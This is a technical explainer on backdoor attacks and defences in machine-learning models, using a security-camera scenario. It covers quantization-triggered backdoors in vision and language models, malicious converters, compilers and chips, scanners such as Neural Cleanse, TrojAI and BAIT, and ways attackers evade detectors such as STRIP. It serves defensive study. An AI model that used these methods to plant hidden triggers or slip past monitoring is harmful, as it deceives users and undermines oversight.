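Many people run language models on their own computers from GGUF files, which often use more complicated rounding than these experiments did. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to nine GGUF formats and three language models, showing that complicated rounding doesn't guarantee protection.

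These attacks should be easier to find than the jacket backdoor, because anyone who asks the converted Gemma model a few dozen ordinary questions will see the keyword repeatedly. The attack relies on users trusting a check of the 32-bit version.

### Comparing the two versions

Testing the converted model on a real camera will expose a general loss of accuracy or a behaviour that needs no trigger, but the accuracy score alone won't reveal a backdoor activated by a rare trigger. At a fifth of a second per picture, testing 10,000 pictures takes about 33 minutes.

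The engineers can learn more by comparing the two versions' answers on each picture. Suppose that rounding alone changes the answer on 50 of the 10,000 pictures, and the backdoor changes it on another five that happen to show the patterned jacket. The engineers then have 55 pictures to examine, five of which show the same jacket. In the ordinary accuracy test, those five were among about 505 errors.

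This comparison works because the 32-bit version behaves correctly when the trigger appears. Like shadow running, it finds nothing if both versions have the backdoor. The comparison also needs pictures that contain the trigger, so the company could widen the search by running the 32-bit model on a server and comparing its outputs with those of test cameras in many places.

### Changing the weights or the rounding

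These backdoors depend on exact rounding, so small changes to the weights before conversion may break them. Ma and colleagues added a little random noise to two backdoored models. This moved some stored weights up or down by one, which disabled the backdoors without noticeably reducing clean accuracy. With more noise, the backdoors returned because the noise undid the adjustments that had hidden them. Even more noise damaged the models as a whole.

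Adding noise did not stop the backdoor in tests by Hong and colleagues, where it still succeeded 97.8% of the time at 8 bits. The company would have to choose the amount of noise without knowing the attack, and too much noise could make matters worse.

Yang and colleagues propose a more directed change, called QVec, which treats the total effect of rounding as a direction and moves the weights the opposite way. This is an example of task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract differences between models to change their behaviour. If *W* is the list of 32-bit weights and *Q*(*W*) is the rounded list, the method calculates

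*δ* = *Q*(*W*) − *W*

*W*′ = *W* − *αδ*

and then quantizes *W*′. The number *α* controls the size of the correction.

In the jacket neuron, rounding raises each weight from 0.2351 to 0.24, so *δ* is 0.0049. With *α* at 0.3, the corrected weight is about 0.2336, which the converter stores as 23. The neuron now calculates 3 × 0.23 − 0.71 = −0.02 and does not activate. A weight of 0.237 moves only to 0.2361 and is still stored as 24.

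The correction changes the stored value of weights close to a rounding boundary, including weights that were not tampered with. If rounding errors are evenly spread and the step size stays the same, the share of weights that change is *α*/(1 + *α*), or about 23% when *α* is 0.3. Each of these weights is stored as the second-nearest value instead of the nearest, which helps explain why the method can reduce accuracy.

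The table compares defences against the attack by Hong and colleagues on MobileNetV2, a model that Google designed for phones. EFRAP changes how the converter rounds weights, and LAC corrects shifts in the values that pass between layers. The QVec row uses a setting that allows a 5% relative loss of accuracy.

| Defence | Clean accuracy at 8 bits | Attack success at 8 bits | Clean accuracy at 4 bits | Attack success at 4 bits |
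|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.7% | 67.9% | 97.9% |
| Random noise | 66.2% | 34.6% | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| EFRAP | 88.3% | 1.3% | 85.1% | 1.5% |
| LAC | 88.2% | 1.3% | 85.5% | 1.3% |
| QVec | 89.0% | 5.2% | 79.6% | 11.1% |

QVec was worse than the two older methods at stopping this attack, but it did better on a harder dataset with a different attack and 4-bit weights. In that test, EFRAP left an attack success rate of 38.6% and cut clean accuracy from 32.6% to 19.5%, while QVec with a stricter accuracy limit left a success rate of 1.7% and a clean accuracy of 32.4%.

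With ResNet-18 on the same harder dataset, the researchers found no correction at 4 bits that met the stricter accuracy limit. In that case, QVec leaves the model and its backdoor unchanged.

On Gemma-2B, QVec reduced use of the attacker's keyword to 0.07% in all three formats. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly at 8 bits (from 39.3% to 38.2%) and more in one 4-bit format (from 38.9% to 31.9%). QVec was less effective against the refusal attack. In one format, the refusal rate was 10.3% with QVec and 3.7% with random noise.

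Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the QVec defence and added extreme weights to enlarge the rounding steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec still lowered the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 8.0%. The attacker's changes had already cut clean accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%, so a company would probably have rejected the model. An attacker might do better by keeping the important weights farther from the rounding boundaries, though this would leave less room to hide the backdoor.

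The company would also have trouble choosing *α*. QVec limits the choice to values that preserve clean accuracy and, if triggered samples are available, uses the one with the lowest attack success rate. A company that doesn't know about the jacket has no such samples, so its results could be worse than the published ones.

### How much rounding is safe

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how far a model's weights must move before its answer to a particular input can change. One of their results gives a lower limit:

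size of the change in weights ≥ *γ*/(√2 × *L*)

Here, *γ* is the margin, the correct answer's score minus the runner-up's. *L* limits how quickly the scores can change as the weights change. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If the camera model has a margin of 2 on a picture and an *L* of 10, its weights must move by at least 0.14 to change the answer. Rounding 500,000 weights in steps of 0.01 can move them by up to 3.5, so the result doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. A step size of 0.0004 would be small enough, but the 256 values available in 8 bits would then cover a range of only about 0.1.

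The company also needs the margin for pictures that contain the trigger, which it can't measure without knowing the trigger. The formula can rule out an attack on a known picture but can't certify the model for every possible jacket.

Evans and Tanner also show that low-rank compression can activate a hidden backdoor. This method replaces a large table of weights with smaller tables that approximate it. Avoiding quantization therefore doesn't remove the risk if the company compresses its models in another way.

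### A compromised rounding step

All the attacks described so far require the attacker to prepare the original model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack, QURA, in which the original model is clean and the conversion tool is malicious. QURA changes whether the tool rounds some weights up or down. For example, it might store 0.237 as 23 instead of 24. Each change is small, but together they produce a backdoor.

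The attacker doesn't need the training data, because the tampered tool uses the calibration images that engineers normally provide. In the CIFAR-10 tests, these were 512 unlabelled images. The table compares a normal conversion with a tampered one. ViT is a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a series of patches.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy after honest conversion | Accuracy after tampering | Attack success |
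|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 90.3% | 89.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 91.1% | 90.5% | 61.3% |
| ViT | 4 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 100% |
| ViT | 8 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

The attack is generally weaker at 8 bits because the smaller rounding steps give the malicious tool less room to alter the model. On a dataset with 200 classes, the attack reached 95.3% success on an 8-bit ResNet-18, but clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5%, a drop that an ordinary test would have caught.

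QURA also depends on a trigger that the malicious tool calculates from the model. With a calculated pattern of 6 by 6 pixels, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time on the 4-bit ResNet-18, compared with 3.3% when the researchers turned off this calculation. An attacker who had already chosen a jacket would therefore find the attack much harder. The attacker would also need to learn which pattern the tool had calculated, then reproduce it in front of the camera.

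Yang and colleagues acknowledge that QVec doesn't protect against a malicious conversion tool. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the converted weights with the originals. If the company's tool is supposed to round to the nearest step, no weight within its range should change by more than 0.005. Storing 0.237 as 0.23 changes it by 0.007, so a simple program could flag it.

The check is harder to interpret if the company uses adaptive rounding, a legitimate method that sometimes rounds a weight away from the nearest value to preserve accuracy. The engineers could instead repeat the conversion on a separate machine with a trusted copy of the tool and compare the resulting files, if the same inputs always produce the same file.

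### Compilers and runtime libraries

A malicious compiler can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, it could add code to a person detector that checks for a particular jacket pattern and returns "no person" when it appears. *ImpNet* (Clifford and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can insert such a backdoor during compilation. Inspecting the training data or the original model won't reveal the backdoor, because neither contains it.

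A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also change a model's outputs, because computers round the results of calculations as well as stored weights. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If the compiler changes the order to 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1, the answer is 1.

Compiling a model usually introduces only tiny differences, but an attacker can train the model to depend on them. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports backdoors that had no effect before compilation and succeeded every time afterward, in tests with three unmodified commercial compilers and two hardware platforms.

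A compromised runtime library causes a similar problem on the camera. If an attacker changes the function that calculates the final answer so that the camera ignores anyone in the jacket, the model image still has a valid hash and signature, and every weight is correct. Secure boot can detect changes made to the library after the supplier signed it, if it covers that file, but it can't detect malicious code that was already there when the supplier signed.

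A company can compare a camera's answers with those from a separate runtime library that uses the same 8-bit weights. This removes most differences caused by quantization, so any remaining disagreement is easier to investigate. The library may still round a few intermediate results differently for harmless reasons, and the comparison can expose the attack only if a test picture contains the trigger. Reviewing the library's source code and building it independently would cover behaviour that the test pictures miss, but many chip makers supply only compiled files.

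### A backdoor shared with the chip

HAMLOCK is an attack that splits a backdoor between a model and a malicious chip. According to Help Net Security, the attack alters neurons in the model so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. A small circuit on the chip detects this by reading as little as one bit of a neuron's output, and another circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

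The simplest version succeeded on every triggered picture in all four datasets. A version that used several neurons succeeded about 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by a few percent at most, and the circuits increased the chip's area by no more than about 0.1%. Measuring power use would not reliably detect the circuits because the increase was usually within normal manufacturing variation, although it reached a few percent on one design.

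The circuit could also activate only after a set number of pictures. If a camera processes one picture every second, a threshold of 10 million would delay the backdoor by about 116 days. A laboratory test and a four-day rollout would both end long before then.

The attacker has to tamper with the chip and also know and alter the model's weights, which is easier if one contractor handles both the chip and the model. If the company later trains a new model from scratch and sends it directly to the cameras, the circuit will probably have no altered neurons to read. But the circuit stays in the chip, and a later compromised model could use it.

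Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, recommends inspecting finished chips for malicious circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. The researchers also suggest checking the compiled model against the chip's layout, but how to do this is still an open research problem. Buying chips from two manufacturers would partly protect the camera company, since the same image should normally produce the same answer on both.

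### From laboratory computers to cameras

Most of these results come from PCs and graphics cards rather than finished devices. Ma and colleagues used Google's real converter, but they trained the attack with a simulation of 8-bit arithmetic because one pass through the training images took about 83 hours on their PC with the real calculations and 2 minutes with the simulation. Their PyTorch Mobile tests included the setting for phone processors, but this is not equivalent to testing on a phone. Chen and colleagues ran QURA on one graphics card.

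The quantization experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues measured models in software. The HAMLOCK researchers used commercial chip-design tools to estimate the size and power of the malicious circuits, and Help Net Security mentions no manufactured chip. The compiler study comes closest to deployment because its compiled models ran on two kinds of hardware, but neither was a camera with its own lens and sensor.

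These details could weaken an attack or change which trigger works. A white square added to a digital picture always has the same colour and position, while a jacket moves, folds and passes through shadow. The camera may also shrink or sharpen the picture before the model receives it. The company's final test should therefore use the signed software image on a production camera, installed through the update service that customers use.

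## Experiments on finding a backdoor before release

Even a test on a finished camera will miss the backdoor if nobody in view wears the patterned jacket that triggers it. Researchers have therefore developed ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The methods a company can use depend on what it has besides the model file.

| Method | What the inspector needs | What may reveal a backdoor |
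|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | The model and some clean pictures | A very small change to any picture forces one answer |
| Activation analysis | The model and its training data | Some pictures produce unusual values inside the model for their label |
| Trained classifier | The model and many others known to be clean or backdoored | The model resembles the backdoored ones |
| Version comparison | The model and a trusted earlier version or base model | A difference that the engineers can't explain |

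### Searching for the smallest trigger

An attacker would have to cover a large part of each picture to make a clean model miss every person, but a small patch with the jacket's pattern is enough in a backdoored model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference. For each answer the model can give, it looks for the smallest patch that forces that answer on a set of clean pictures.

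The patch consists of a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered picture is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*

The program leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts *m* and *p* to make this total as small as possible:

(model's error on *x*′ if the chosen answer were correct) + *λ* × (sum of *m*)

The first part pushes the model towards the chosen answer, the second keeps the patch small, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

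Suppose the camera company also sells a model that chooses among seven answers. The search produces these invented sizes:

| Answer | Smallest trigger (pixels) | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 62 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 55 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 58 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Car | 70 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Bicycle | 66 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Parcel | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty scene | 12 | 48 | 6.5 |

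The median size is 60, and the median of the seven distances from it is 5. Multiplying 5 by 1.4826 gives 7.4, a substitute for the standard deviation that one extreme value hardly affects. Dividing each distance by 7.4 gives the anomaly index. The test flags an answer if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so it flags "empty scene". The method's published code includes a backdoored traffic-sign model whose smallest trigger measures 16.1 against a median of 64.5, for an index of 3.65.

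If the jacket's pattern needed 50 pixels instead of 12, the index would be 1.3 and the model would pass. If a clean model needed only 44 pixels for "empty scene", the index would be 2.2 and the company would get a false alarm.

The test doesn't work on the company's original model, which has only two answers. Two sizes are always equally far from their median, so both always get an index of 0.67. The company would instead have to compare the sizes with those from clean models of the same design.

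Later attacks exploited the assumption that a trigger is small and always the same. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that change the whole picture so slightly that people can hardly see it. Others are ordinary objects, such as a red car, so the attacker doesn't edit the picture. Trigger searches can also fail when several triggers lead to the same answer.

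A successful search may still return a patch that few people recognize. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from a list of eight options. With one reconstruction method, 92% recognized a clownfish but only 5% recognized elephant skin, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. The camera company might therefore learn that some trigger seems to make its model report "empty scene" without learning that the trigger is a jacket.

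### Outliers in the training pictures

The company has its own training pictures, so it can also search them for poisoned ones. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed using activations, the numbers a model's neurons produce for a given input. The engineers run every training picture through the finished model and record the activations near the end of the network. They then take all the pictures with one label and use a program to sort them into two groups.

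Most pictures labelled "no person" show empty gardens and driveways. The poisoned ones show people, and the model classifies them as "no person" only because it detects the jacket. The activations for these pictures may therefore form a separate group, which an engineer can inspect. The company can then remove or relabel the poisoned pictures and retrain the model.

A related method from 2018, called spectral signatures, gives each picture a score. For pictures with the same label, it finds the direction *v* in which their activations vary most. If *aᵢ* is the list of activations for picture *i* and *ā* is the average list, the score is

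*sᵢ* = ((*aᵢ* − *ā*)·*v*)²

Suppose 990 clean pictures have a value of 0 along this direction and ten poisoned ones have a value of 10. The average is 0.1, so each clean picture scores 0.01 and each poisoned one about 98. The company would discard the highest-scoring pictures.

This method works only if the poisoned samples cause the largest variation. With a few poisoned pictures among 50,000, the main difference might be between day and night, and the poisoned pictures wouldn't stand out. According to a textbook page from eCampusOntario, cleaning training data works better when much of it is poisoned. The few hundred samples that were enough to plant a backdoor in tests by Souly and colleagues would be hard to find this way.

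Attackers can also hide the separation between the activations of poisoned and clean pictures. In 2023, Qi and colleagues added some training pictures that contained the trigger but had the correct label. The model could then no longer treat the trigger as a simple signal, and the two sets of activations became more alike.

### Classifiers trained on other models

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize backdoored models. For Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), Xu and colleagues trained many small models, some clean and some with various backdoors. They ran a set of specially chosen inputs through each model and trained a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs. An inspector can then check a suspect model with the same inputs, without its training data.

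Other classifiers use a model's weights instead, either individually or summarized by simple statistics such as the largest and average weight in each layer. Once trained, such a classifier can check another model very quickly. Reese and colleagues point out that it gives only a probability of a backdoor, whereas a trigger search can produce a patch that an engineer can test.

Weight classifiers have trouble with models that started from different random weights, because the same feature may end up in neuron 3 of one model and neuron 80 of another. Sorting the weights by size removes this difference but also discards their positions. On small models for reading digits, sorting raised a classifier's score from 0.54 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On street-scene models that started from shared pretrained weights, sorting lowered the score for one model design from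 1.0 to 0.80.

### What TrojAI measured

Most researchers test a detector on backdoors they have planted themselves. The TrojAI programme provided a more independent comparison. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran it from 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. The test teams, led by NIST, trained clean and backdoored models, gave some to the competing research teams, and kept the rest secret. The research teams submitted their detectors as software and received scores on the secret models.

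The programme's main score was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The table shows results for trigger search in several rounds, with the lowest and highest scores where the report lists more than one team.

| Round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
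| Text sentiment, April 2021 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

These figures cover only the rounds where Reese and colleagues considered trigger search successful, a little more than half of the total. They call trigger search arguably the programme's most successful approach, although it takes much more computation than weight analysis. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models when there was a set of known example models for comparison. The camera model is small, so weight analysis should help the company if it can afford to train the example models.

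The company can't tell from an AUC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the score above which it flags a model. Suppose it chooses a threshold that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If 1% of models are backdoored, then out of 1,000 models the detector flags nine of the ten backdoored ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, about 8%, have a backdoor.

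Some false alarms reveal a real weakness. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models can learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts. A camera model trained on few pictures of people in raincoats might miss anyone in yellow, even with no attacker involved. The company would want to fix that model too, but it shouldn't conclude that someone had tampered with the training data.

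### Unfamiliar and weaker backdoors

A company's detector has to recognize attacks that its designers didn't have in their examples. To measure this, TrojAI's evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and poorly in the other two. Another team's submissions gradually improved on all three, but still did less well outside their own round.

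A detector could fail completely when the task changed. One kind of weight analysis, which also used the model's response to sample triggers, scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.51 on the harder object-detection round. The evaluators also found that many detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The camera company could easily cause this problem by changing these settings between versions.

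The evaluators also tested backdoors that work only some of the time. In a question-answering round, the planted answers in these weaker models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while the official round required more than 0.75. The detectors' median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Detection declined much more for language models, where four detectors had perfect scores in the official round, but at least one of them did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors.

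A burglar would want a jacket that triggers the backdoor every time, but an attacker who hopes to disrupt a million cameras might settle for a third of them, which could make the backdoor somewhat harder to detect. TrojAI's early rounds also used mostly simple attacks, so its scores are a weaker guide to how detectors would perform against an attacker who has studied them.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

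A trusted earlier model makes weight analysis easier if the company fine-tuned the new version from it. The engineers can subtract the old weights from the new ones and examine only what changed. Reese and colleagues report the effect of this subtraction on otherwise identical weight classifiers:

| TrojAI round | Without a reference model | With a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
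| Image classification, 2022 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The subtraction helped in three rounds but made no useful difference in the hard object-detection round. It helps little if the company retrains from new random weights.

Comparing behaviour also works after full retraining. The engineers can run both versions on the same pictures and examine the disagreements, as they did for the 32-bit and 8-bit models. They can also repeat the trigger search on both, which solves the problem of the model having only two possible answers. If it takes a 60-pixel patch to make version 7 miss a person but only a 12-pixel patch for version 8, they should find out why before releasing version 8.

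As with shadow running, neither comparison helps if version 7 already had the backdoor.

### Scanners for language models

*Neural Cleanse* runs a separate search for each answer in a short list, but a language model can produce far too many different texts for an inspector to do this. BAIT, the trigger-search method that one winning team used in TrojAI's language-model rounds, reconstructs the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. This works because training a model to produce "click this link now" after a trigger also makes it assign unusually high probability to "this link now" when given "click".

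BAIT tries each word or word fragment as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusually high confidence regardless of the prompt. On 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older search methods. It suits backdoors that produce a fixed response. It would have much less to detect if a backdoor made the model write insecure code in many different ways.

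Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models' tendency to memorize their poisoned training examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether they change the model's outputs and internal attention suspiciously. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. When the backdoor produced a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. On six models trained to write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most.

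Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

*TokenScanner* (2026) tested for false alarms more carefully. Its scanner checks small add-on files for image generators by trying every entry in the generator's vocabulary. For each attack setting, the researchers trained 120 clean add-ons with the same training settings as the backdoored ones, and the scanner flagged none of them. This makes it less likely that the scanner was reacting to training settings, as many TrojAI detectors did. Words similar to the trigger often activated the backdoor too, which gives a scanner more chances to find it.

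Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, a calculation on the weights ranked a piece of the trigger above everything else in the vocabulary. When Khilar changed the attack to avoid the scan, it recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models. In eight of those models, the attacker's changes included random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. The work comes from one independent researcher, but it tests an attacker who adapts, which many detector studies do not.

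Scanners that look for one fixed phrase also miss other kinds of triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by a set of short strings spread through a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model.

### Probes of internal activations

A linear probe is a simple test of a model's activations. To build one, researchers average the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor, average those for ordinary inputs, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction *d*. For a new input with activations *a*, the probe calculates *a*·*d*, and a high value suggests that the backdoor is active.

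TrojAI's evaluators built probes for language models whose triggers they knew. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they got an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when they had planted the backdoor by training with the attacker's response always directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

Some probes don't require knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which such probes, based on general contrasting statements, had an AUC above 0.99 on models built like those in *Sleeper Agents*. But the researchers had planted those backdoors for the experiment, and a different backdoor may leave other traces.

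*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase that its developers planted during its initial training. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the model's activations as English through the middle and later layers, because the activations carried the signal to switch in a direction that those probes didn't measure.

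A more basic limitation of probes as a check before release is that they react only when a trigger appears in the input. A probe on the camera model would detect nothing until someone showed the model the jacket, so probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that an attacker can build some backdoors that no practical test will detect. "Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Suppose that a test *D* examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

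|P(*D* answers "backdoored" for the backdoored model) − P(*D* answers "backdoored" for an honest model)|

is negligible. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an impossibly long time, such as trying every possible key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses longer keys.

The black-box result applies to an inspector who can send inputs to the model and see its answers but can't look inside. The attacker adds a small program to an ordinary model. The program checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the program gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would mean forging a signature, so the result holds as long as the signature scheme is secure. The camera company relies on the same kind of assumption when it signs its updates.

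An inspector who can see the whole model might notice the part that checks signatures. The white-box result covers inspectors who have the weights, the design and the training data, but it applies only to certain learning methods, which fill part of the model with random numbers and train the rest. The attacker trains the model as prescribed, on the prescribed data, but chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard.

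*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to networks whose inner workings the attacker has scrambled. In images, the trigger can be in the least significant bits of the pixels. For language models, the researchers assume there is a way to hide a signal in text without changing its apparent meaning.

These proofs show that an inspector can't rule out every possible backdoor, but not that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. They depend on an attacker who builds a signature check or chooses the model's random numbers, and an attacker who slips jacket pictures into a dataset does neither. Training then creates whatever shortcut reduces the model's errors, and that shortcut often leaves traces, as the TrojAI results show. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) states this distinction in its title.

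The signature trigger would also be hard to use on a security camera. A burglar can't control the last bit of every pixel by wearing a particular jacket, because light and sensor noise change those bits from one picture to the next. The trigger would be easier to use on a phone that accepts picture files from other people.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors are undetectable, so researchers have looked for ways to remove them without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible for some tasks. Their methods rely on known properties of the correct answers and only need to query the model.

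For example, suppose the correct answer for two numbers *a* and *b* is always 3*a* + 5*b*, and a backdoored model gives the right answer except on a few secret trigger inputs. One trigger is (2, 4), where the answer should be 26. The user can get this answer without entering (2, 4) by picking a random pair, such as (10, 3), and querying the model on that pair and on the sum of the two pairs, (12, 7). The model returns 45 and 71, and 71 − 45 = 26.

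If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and each query, taken alone, is a random input, this calculation fails at most 2% of the time. Repeating it three times with new random pairs and taking the majority answer lowers the chance of an error to about 0.12%.

Nobody knows a similar rule for pictures of people. Adding a random picture to a picture of a burglar doesn't produce two new pictures whose answers reveal the answer for the original, so the proof doesn't give the camera company a method it can use.

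Practical removal methods offer no such guarantee. One, called SEAM, retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels to remove both its ability to do its task and the backdoor. Retraining on a small set of correctly labelled pictures then restores that ability. The company could use SEAM without knowing whether the model had a backdoor.

TrojAI measured backdoor removal with a score called fidelity, which multiplies the share of attack success removed by the share of accuracy kept. If a treatment cut the jacket's success rate from 100% to 20% and the camera model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity would be 0.80 × 0.95, about 0.76. In an image-classification round, a simple method that removed weights had a fidelity of 0.52 and left even clean models just 51% accurate. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard shown in the final report also scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues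 consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### What the camera maker and a buyer can check

Besides running a scanner, the camera company can look for outliers in its training pictures, retrain without a suspicious group, and check whether the smallest trigger that makes the model report "no person" becomes larger. It can train several clean models of the same design on separately checked data and use them to set its alarm thresholds. It can also use a machine it trusts to generate the random numbers for training, which would block the white-box attack if the training software has not been compromised.

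With these checks, the company can show that version 8 has no shortcut small enough for its search to find and that its training data contains no obvious group of odd pictures, but it can't rule out a backdoor. The checks also have to cover the file the cameras will run, since a backdoor that quantization activates can pass a scan of the 32-bit model. No scan of the model alone would find the malicious circuit in a HAMLOCK attack.

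A buyer who has only the finished file can't inspect the training data or retrain without part of it. The buyer can run a trigger search with their own pictures, or use a weight classifier if someone has trained one on similar models. If the file is in a compressed format for one type of chip, many scanners won't work on it without changes. A buyer who learns which public base model the seller used can compare the file with it, if the seller hasn't changed the design. If the buyer plans to adapt the model, a clean scan beforehand may offer little assurance, as BadBone showed.

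Suppose a company uses a detector that finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If the company initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, a pass would lower that to about 0.11%, but only for backdoors like those in the detector's tests. For a backdoor built to evade the detector, the chance would stay close to 1%. If the company releases a clean model every month, it should also expect about one false alarm a year, and it needs to decide in advance who may overrule the detector and on what evidence.

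## Experiments on detecting a backdoor on devices and across a fleet

An inspector who checks the camera model before release has to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Run-time detectors work while the model is in use, checking each input as the model processes it. A burglar has to show the camera the trigger to activate the backdoor, so a detector could raise an alert on that input even when the model answers "no person".

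### Mixing each picture with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, started from the fact that a good trigger works on almost any picture. If someone blends a picture of the jacket with other pictures, the backdoored model should keep giving the attacker's answer. A clean picture should lose its clear answer when something else covers it. The method has five steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the incoming picture.
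2. Blend each copy with a different clean picture from a stored set.
3. Run the model on every mixture and record the probability it gives to each answer.
4. Calculate the entropy of each result, a measure of how unsure the model is, and take the average.
5. Flag the incoming picture if the average falls below a threshold.

For a mixture to which the model gives probabilities *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the entropy is

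*H* = −(*y*₁ log₂ *y*₁ + *y*₂ log₂ *y*₂ + …)

Suppose the camera model gives a typical clean mixture a 60% chance of "person" and a 40% chance of "no person", which is an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the jacket pushes "no person" to 99% in every mixture, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The company would have to store pictures of people for the blending, because an empty driveway mixed with other empty driveways also gives a confident "no person".

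The company can set the threshold without any triggered pictures by running the procedure on clean pictures and picking the value that only 1% of them fall below. With 100 mixtures per picture and a 1% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a square trigger. They missed none in four other combinations of trigger and dataset, each tested on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures. Detection worked equally well on large triggers, which often escape *Neural Cleanse*. A very shallow model was slightly harder to protect, with 0.6% of triggered pictures missed, which could matter for small devices.

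*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the idea beyond images, but by then STRIP's main weakness was known. STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else the picture shows, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not effective against triggers that work only on certain classes. An attacker could exploit this in the camera by adding training pictures in which the jacket hangs beside an ordinary visitor, with the correct label "person". The backdoor would then respond only to someone wearing the jacket, and mixing in pictures of other people would no longer give a fixed answer.

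### Later attacks on STRIP

An attacker can also train the model to be unsure about mixtures that contain the trigger. Gao and colleagues tried this by giving such mixtures random labels during training. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and STRIP's threshold could no longer separate triggered inputs from clean ones. But the entropy of clean pictures also rose to an abnormal level, which would have warned a careful user. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoided this problem on handwritten digits by penalizing any shift from the original entropy values during training, so that triggered inputs passed the threshold.

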